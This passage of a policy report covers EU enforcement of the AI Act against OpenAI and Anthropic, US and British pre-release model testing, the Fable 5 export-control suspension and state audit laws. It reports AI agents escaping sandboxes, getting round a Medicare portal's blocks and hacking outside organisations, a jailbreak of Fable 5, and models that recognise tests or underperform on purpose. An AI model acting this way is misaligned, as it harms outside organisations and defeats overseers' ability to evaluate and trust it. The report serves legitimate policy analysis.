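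The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California is likely to win in penalties from OpenAI. For a large developer, though, losing access to the EU market would probably cost more than a fine.

These powers make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's full sense. The Office can also learn of problems that a developer has not reported. According to the European Commission, employees of AI companies can use a confidential whistleblower tool, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert can justify an evaluation.

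### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq reports that it sent two sets of information requests on 29 August 2026. The first set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 gives the figure of 30 for the first set instead, and says that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

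The Commission did not name the recipients. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the same report, as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Also on 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so some of the October coverage may describe those requests, which were by then six weeks old.

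The Commission then sent more specific questions, but accounts differ on when. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission demanded answers from the two companies by 12 October, and Bloomberg also says the Commission approached them in October. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that specific questions about the incidents had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. There may have been separate rounds. Hers is the most direct account, and she distinguished these questions from the earlier requests, which the companies had answered.

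The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which of them had affected Europe and which models were involved. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Finally, it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question may be the most important, because developers cannot report what their agents are doing if they cannot follow it.

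Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The gaps could therefore result from ignorance as well as deliberate concealment. A company can answer every question honestly and still omit an intrusion it has not noticed, as OpenAI would have done if asked about the Medicare portal in July.

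On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des*, those replies arrived on 24 November. Later coverage repeats Bloomberg's account and reports no decision to open proceedings. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company broke the law, but it could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

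Other developers have had similar incidents. In October Virkkunen mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission proceeds against only two companies, they will probably complain of unequal treatment, as OpenAI has in the United States.

### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

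The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents.

The rest of the text gives this reading considerable support. OpenAI says the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran mainly on an internal research model, which no customer could buy. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before release, and its preamble says that providers' obligations apply once a model is on the market. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation,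 to collect data. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a sandbox, so the attack was an accident rather than a trial of this kind.

According to Punto Informatico, citing Euronews, a Commission official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, since a company should not be able to avoid responsibility for damage outside its laboratory by calling the activity a test, but it is hard to find in the Act's wording. Article 2(8) depends on whether a model has gone on the market, which under the Act means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server affects the market even though no one has supplied it in that sense.

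The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's *development*. Lawmakers would have had little reason to include that word if the Act covered nothing before release. According to the preamble, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, which under the Commission's guidelines begins when the main training run starts. On this view, Article 2(8) protects ordinary research, and Article 55 is a more specific rule for the few models that can do damage before release.

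The companies can reply that the two provisions are consistent. A developer might have no duty under Article 55 until it releases a model, and then have to show that it considered the risks created during development, such as stolen parameters or tampered training data. The preamble also supports this reading, since it says that the research exclusion does not affect the duty to comply when a model later goes on the market.

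The Commission still has a case despite that reply. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether the company's risk assessment for a model it did release considered that agents from the same line of models had escaped their sandboxes. It would not need to prove that the break-in itself violated the Act. A developer that knew of an escape and left it out of its report to the AI Office would be in a difficult position whichever reading of Article 2(8) is correct.

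The exemption may also not cover some of the tests, because it applies only to activity before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU when OpenAI tested it in July, that part of the test was not pre-market research. The same question arises for the Claude models that breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests. A company might answer that a version with reduced safeguards is a different model from the one it sells. That argument is hard to sustain, because the guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

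The companies seem right that the escape of an unreleased model does not by itself break the Act, though the Commission also seems right that it can examine how they assessed the risks of models they have released. This would leave a gap for models that a developer never sells, but the guidelines narrow it by treating internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines could therefore cover an internal agent that helps run a developer's commercial service, but a test of hacking ability is much harder to fit within these criteria.

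Timing is another obstacle to a fine. The duties existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Article 101, which provides for fines, did not apply until 2 August. Courts are wary of penalties that come into force after the conduct they punish. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued into August, an inadequate reply to its questions or a later incident, such as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox on 20 September.

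### Checking what developers tell the regulator

Information requests are useful only to the extent that the Commission can check the answers. Before August, it had to rely on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that point, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body to have tested Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Agence Europe reports.

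The Commission can now demand access under Article 92 and fine a company that refuses. It can begin an evaluation only if it finds the company's information insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk, and it then needs staff who can do the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for evaluations. Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety. These staff supervise every general-purpose model on the EU market, while a single frontier developer can assign more people than that to one model.

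Regulators also depend on developers before any investigation begins. The provider calculates whether its training exceeded 10^25 operations, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether an incident was serious enough to report. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, with support from researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on such self-declarations. Uuk reports that the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

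This objection is fair, though it applies to most regulation. Tax authorities also start with what a taxpayer declares, which works because they can check it against records from banks and employers. The AI Office has few comparable records. Hugging Face's logs recorded what OpenAI's agents had done there, and the victims of other intrusions may hold similar evidence, so the Office could learn a lot by collecting reports from victims as well as developers. The Office could also ask cloud companies to confirm how much computing power a developer bought, although the Commission's powers under Article 91 cover only the model's provider.

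### AI agents and the Act's categories

The Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in common use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on assumptions that agents do not satisfy: that a system's components are known when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a clear role.

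The paper begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending business. The first attempt lost money, and an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system, with the model unchanged, ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have given an accurate result there but would not have predicted what happened at the newspaper. The Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and robustness, do not capture that kind of failure well.

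The Act's risk categories can also miss dangerous systems. A loan assistant is high-risk because lending is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while an office agent that can send payments and install software may not be, although it can quickly do more damage. The systemic-risk rules partly make up for this because they apply to a powerful model however its customers use it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code of Practice protects against misuse much more fully than the Act itself does.

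The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. If OpenAI sells an agent that runs on its own model, the Office can examine both. If another company builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority has to investigate the agent while the Office investigates the model, and each may need evidence that the other holds. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division to complicate enforcement and delay intervention.

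The accountability chain can also change while an agent is running, for example when it passes part of a job to another company's agent. Article 25 moves responsibility when a company renames, modifies or repurposes a system, all of which are human decisions. It has no rule for a change the agent makes itself. A regulator could hold the bank responsible for giving the agent that freedom, but would have to rely on the bank's general duties as a deployer.

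## Government testing of models before release in the United States and Britain

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine new models only when developers offer them, because, unlike the European Commission, they cannot demand access or fine a developer that refuses. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used export control law to force Anthropic's two newest models offline three days after their release.

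### How a government test runs

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its core work, checking whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, has remained largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

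A test begins when the developer gives evaluators access to a model that the public cannot yet use. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Refusals would hide what the model can do, and somebody may later find a way around them. The evaluators can also attack the version with its safeguards in place to see how hard it is to "jailbreak", or get to do something the safeguards should block. A model with dangerous abilities and strong safeguards can do badly on the first test and well on the second.

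The evaluators then set tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a simulated network. For chemistry, CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well from memory.

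Agents are harder to test than models that answer questions. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way. An evaluator who checked only whether OpenAI's agent found figures on Australian medicine spending would not have noticed that it got around the Medicare portal's blocks.

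Finally, the evaluators report their findings to the developer, who may add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead unchanged. NIST describes any product improvements that follow as voluntary. CAISI can therefore question a developer and judge its model, but it cannot impose consequences itself. Under Bovens's definition, this counts as accountability only if some other body can act on CAISI's findings.

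### The American agreements, order and framework

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. But no statute establishes CAISI, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress.

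Meanwhile, the administration was considering a stronger system, largely because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed a version that set the period at 30 days.

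The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "other trusted partners", which comes before the public launch. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

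Because the test is classified, the agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate". They could tell a developer that its model is covered without saying which task it passed or how close it was to the threshold. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers and could put them in training data, but secrecy about the criteria is harder to justify, since companies need to know in advance what rules apply to them.

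The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. The framework leaves out open models, which is a strange choice for pre-release testing because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

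*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face attack was such an incident. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Even the companies that helped with it were relying largely on memory of what officials had shown them. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics worried the government was deciding who got a head start.

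It is also unclear who has the staff to do the testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that staff cuts have removed decades of cybersecurity experience from government and that the Treasury, which shares the lead under the order, lacks the expertise to run a response to AI risks. CAISI has the expertise, but its annual budget is only $10 million. In June officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that in November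 the center still had no permanent head and was not publishing research, and that former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The loss of public reports matters because they let people outside government judge both the model and the testers. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) made a narrower case for them, praising CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and where they have security weaknesses.

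### Britain's access to new models

The British institute has had more money than CAISI and, until recently, very good access. Besides testing Mythos, it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's next models before their June release. But its access depends entirely on developers' goodwill, because no British law requires them to hand over a model.

That became a problem in September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model the previous month. The US government had reportedly asked to see new models first. Such a request would fit the June order, which gives the government access before any other trusted partner, presumably including a foreign testing institute.

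Even a delay of a few weeks could leave the institute with no time to test a model before its public launch, while the developer can still fix problems easily. Two independent teams are also more likely to find a flaw than one. The United States has a reasonable interest in limiting who handles a model with its safeguards removed. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there, but a developer might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all.

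### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

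Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

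The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Those results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence.

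#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analyses the letter after Bloomberg published it. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

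The first provision, a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, does not obviously justify cutting off a nurse in Canada. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so giving a foreign engineer the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably count. But a customer never receives the weights, and only sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back.

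Commerce's earlier rules favour Anthropic on this point. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Commerce might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

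Another theory, which Rozenshtein considers at least plausible, is that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that a model might produce such information for a hacker. This theory could support controls on particular answers, but it gives less support to a ban on all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

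Commerce also skipped some steps that could have tested its reasoning. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and whether other companies' models had the same ability (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

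#### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, though his letter did not mention Fable 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. S&P Global calls the withdrawal a partial reversal, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Spencer Fane both describe the controls as lifted. The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June over the order, but the withdrawal a week later left a court little reason to decide whether the order was lawful.

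In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

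The episode shows that Washington can stop a released model without a licensing law. In July, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route. The law-firm commentary in Mondaq (2026) had already predicted that the framework might be close to mandatory in practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, after a request from Washington.

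Anthropic faced a severe consequence before it had seen the written evidence or could formally answer it, which is the wrong order for accountability. Spencer Fane notes that the letter ending the controls sets no criteria for imposing them again and provides no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no say either. If the bank's loan assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening, and neither the bank nor its vendor could have asked Commerce to reconsider.

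### What a clean test can prove

The government's testers missed a jailbreak that Amazon found within days of the release. Even a good test gives limited evidence that something will not happen, so the miss does not mean that they were careless. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out under those conditions, but a failed attempt may mean only that the evaluators used the wrong prompt or gave the model poor tools.

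Suppose evaluators run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous behavior per run is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

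The true rate could be far lower than 1%, or even zero. But if it were 1%, a million runs would produce about 10,000 failures, and a popular model quickly reaches a million conversations. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure. That may be practical for short questions, but not for an agent that spends hours on each task.

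The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question 300 times reveals very little about how the model would answer other questions. Some real users also look for the failure deliberately, so their prompts are not random. If a safeguard blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For Fable 5, Anthropic responds that the few replies that get past the new classifier lack enough detail to help an attacker, and that it monitors use to catch attacks that succeed.

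Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a more serious problem because it can make all the test runs unrepresentative in the same way. Bengio and colleagues described it in 2026 as increasingly common. In 2025 several research teams found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, and some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness.

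If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, evaluators can learn about its ordinary behaviour only from the runs in which it suspected nothing. Suppose it suspected a test in 270 of the 300 runs and had no failures in the other 30. Its failure rate in ordinary use could still be as high as about 10%. In practice, the evaluators would not know which runs had gone unsuspected, or whether any had. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make a low score misleading.

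Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and look for patterns inside the model that match this suspicion. None of these methods is reliable enough for evaluators to take a clean result at face value. It makes sense to treat a clean result as a reason to release a model gradually and watch it closely, and a bad result as a much stronger reason to wait. The private auditors that some laws call for would not solve this problem, because confirming that a company ran the tests it promised does not establish what the tests prove.

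### Should governments have to approve models?

In the United States, a drug company has to give the regulator evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets published safety standards. In both cases, the regulator can refuse approval. Under the voluntary AI framework, the government has to notice a problem and then find a law that lets it act.

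At least one company that would need government approval for its AI models supports such a system. Shortly before the Fable letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the idea when it complained about the letter, asking for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its support is open to some suspicion because a large developer can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor, but the merits of the argument do not depend on who makes it. Rozenshtein, who has no model to sell, also thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

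The most obvious objection to requiring a licence is delay. The American drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application for a new medicine in about ten months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its model twice. Waiting also carries a safety risk, because defenders use these models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts gave this as one reason when they asked the government to lift the restrictions on Anthropic. A licence also cannot delay foreign models that people can already download. A fixed deadline would help, because the developer could start selling the model if the regulator had not objected in time. The order's 30 days might be enough for a focused test, though not for finding rare failures.

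A government that can approve models can also use that power politically, by withholding approval to punish a company or granting it quickly to help a friendly one. Anthropic had angered the administration earlier in the year by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. When Commerce issued the Fable letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated. The White House had also removed Fall's predecessor at CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his past ties to Anthropic. These events don't prove that the Fable order was retaliation.

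This objection applies at least as strongly to the present system. Commerce acted by private letter under a statute that does not specifically address AI models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, such one-off directives may be the government's only option. A licensing law could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Those protections would not stop a determined president from pressuring a regulator, but they would give the company a basis for challenging the regulator's decision.

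General-purpose models also fit the medical comparison badly because nobody knows all their uses. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and an aircraft for particular operating limits, so trials can focus on those, but no trial can cover everything people will ask a model to do. A regulator therefore can't promise that an approved model is safe in general. The objection is weaker against a narrower licence that depends only on whether a model crosses a stated threshold for, say, cyberattacks, and whether its safeguards are good enough if it does. Regulators of banks or medical devices could still judge the products that companies build on the model.

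Approval in other industries has failed when the regulator relied too much on the company. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that American officials had left much of the certification work to Boeing's staff and had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. An AI regulator with CAISI's budget would be similarly dependent on developers. Official approval based on a developer's own tests might even do harm if customers took it as a reason to stop checking the model themselves.

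A licence required only at release may come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal during internal tests, and a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented either. Drug companies need the regulator's clearance before they try a new medicine on people, and aircraft makers need a special certificate before they fly a prototype. An AI law could similarly require permission for tests that combine strong hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Permission would depend on how the developer will contain the model and who can shut it down. Developers run far more tests than aircraft makers fly prototypes, so the rule would have to cover only the few tests that could harm outsiders.

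## Outside audits of AI developers under state and proposed federal law

No American government licenses AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor to check whether they followed their stated policies and legal duties. CAISI's testing, by contrast, measures what a model can do.

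### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish the framework and send the risk assessments.

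The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It leaves the company to decide how much risk is too much, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include breaking the company's own framework, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to report an incident.

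A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Few incidents trigger these deadlines, because the definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI did not have to report it.

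The law also protects employees who warn a regulator or their employer about a catastrophic danger or a violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This protection is important in a law based on disclosure because staff may be the only people who can tell that a company's practice differs from its published framework. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that an agent had escaped would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

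In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of the law by Scott Singer and twelve others. It observes that some previously hypothetical risks were documented during the law's first year, such as models entering outside databases without permission. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Verification is the less developed part, and the study calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study also leaves some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Outsiders have little evidence of their own so far because the Office of Emergency Services does not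 have to start publishing its anonymised summaries until January 2027.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of it follows California's law. The main addition is an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These controls are the procedures that make staff follow the rules, such as specifying who must approve a release. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted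 report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

An audit would find problems that disclosure alone does not reveal. California alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, but the state investigated only after the Hugging Face attack became public. In Illinois, an outside auditor will check every year whether developers follow their policies, even if no one suspects a problem.

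California has so far focused on ensuring that competent auditors exist. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising auditors as "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO.

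An earlier version of SB 813 contained a legal presumption that might have protected developers in civil lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The signed law provides only that an audit under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI model caused harm. A developer accused of negligence could show the jury a clean audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the claimant could reply that the auditor never examined the feature that caused the injury. The audit would help less against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the developer took care.

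A critical audit is as relevant as a clean one, so a developer that volunteers for an audit risks having its findings reach a jury, with no guaranteed benefit in return. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, because it would have made injured people bear the losses from an auditor's mistakes, but without it perhaps few companies will volunteer.

New York's RAISE Act, in its amended form, uses the same basic template as the California and Illinois laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The main differences are in deadlines, audits and penalties:

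| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
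| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer that operates in all three states will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Illinois could therefore lead to audits of every large American developer without action by Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

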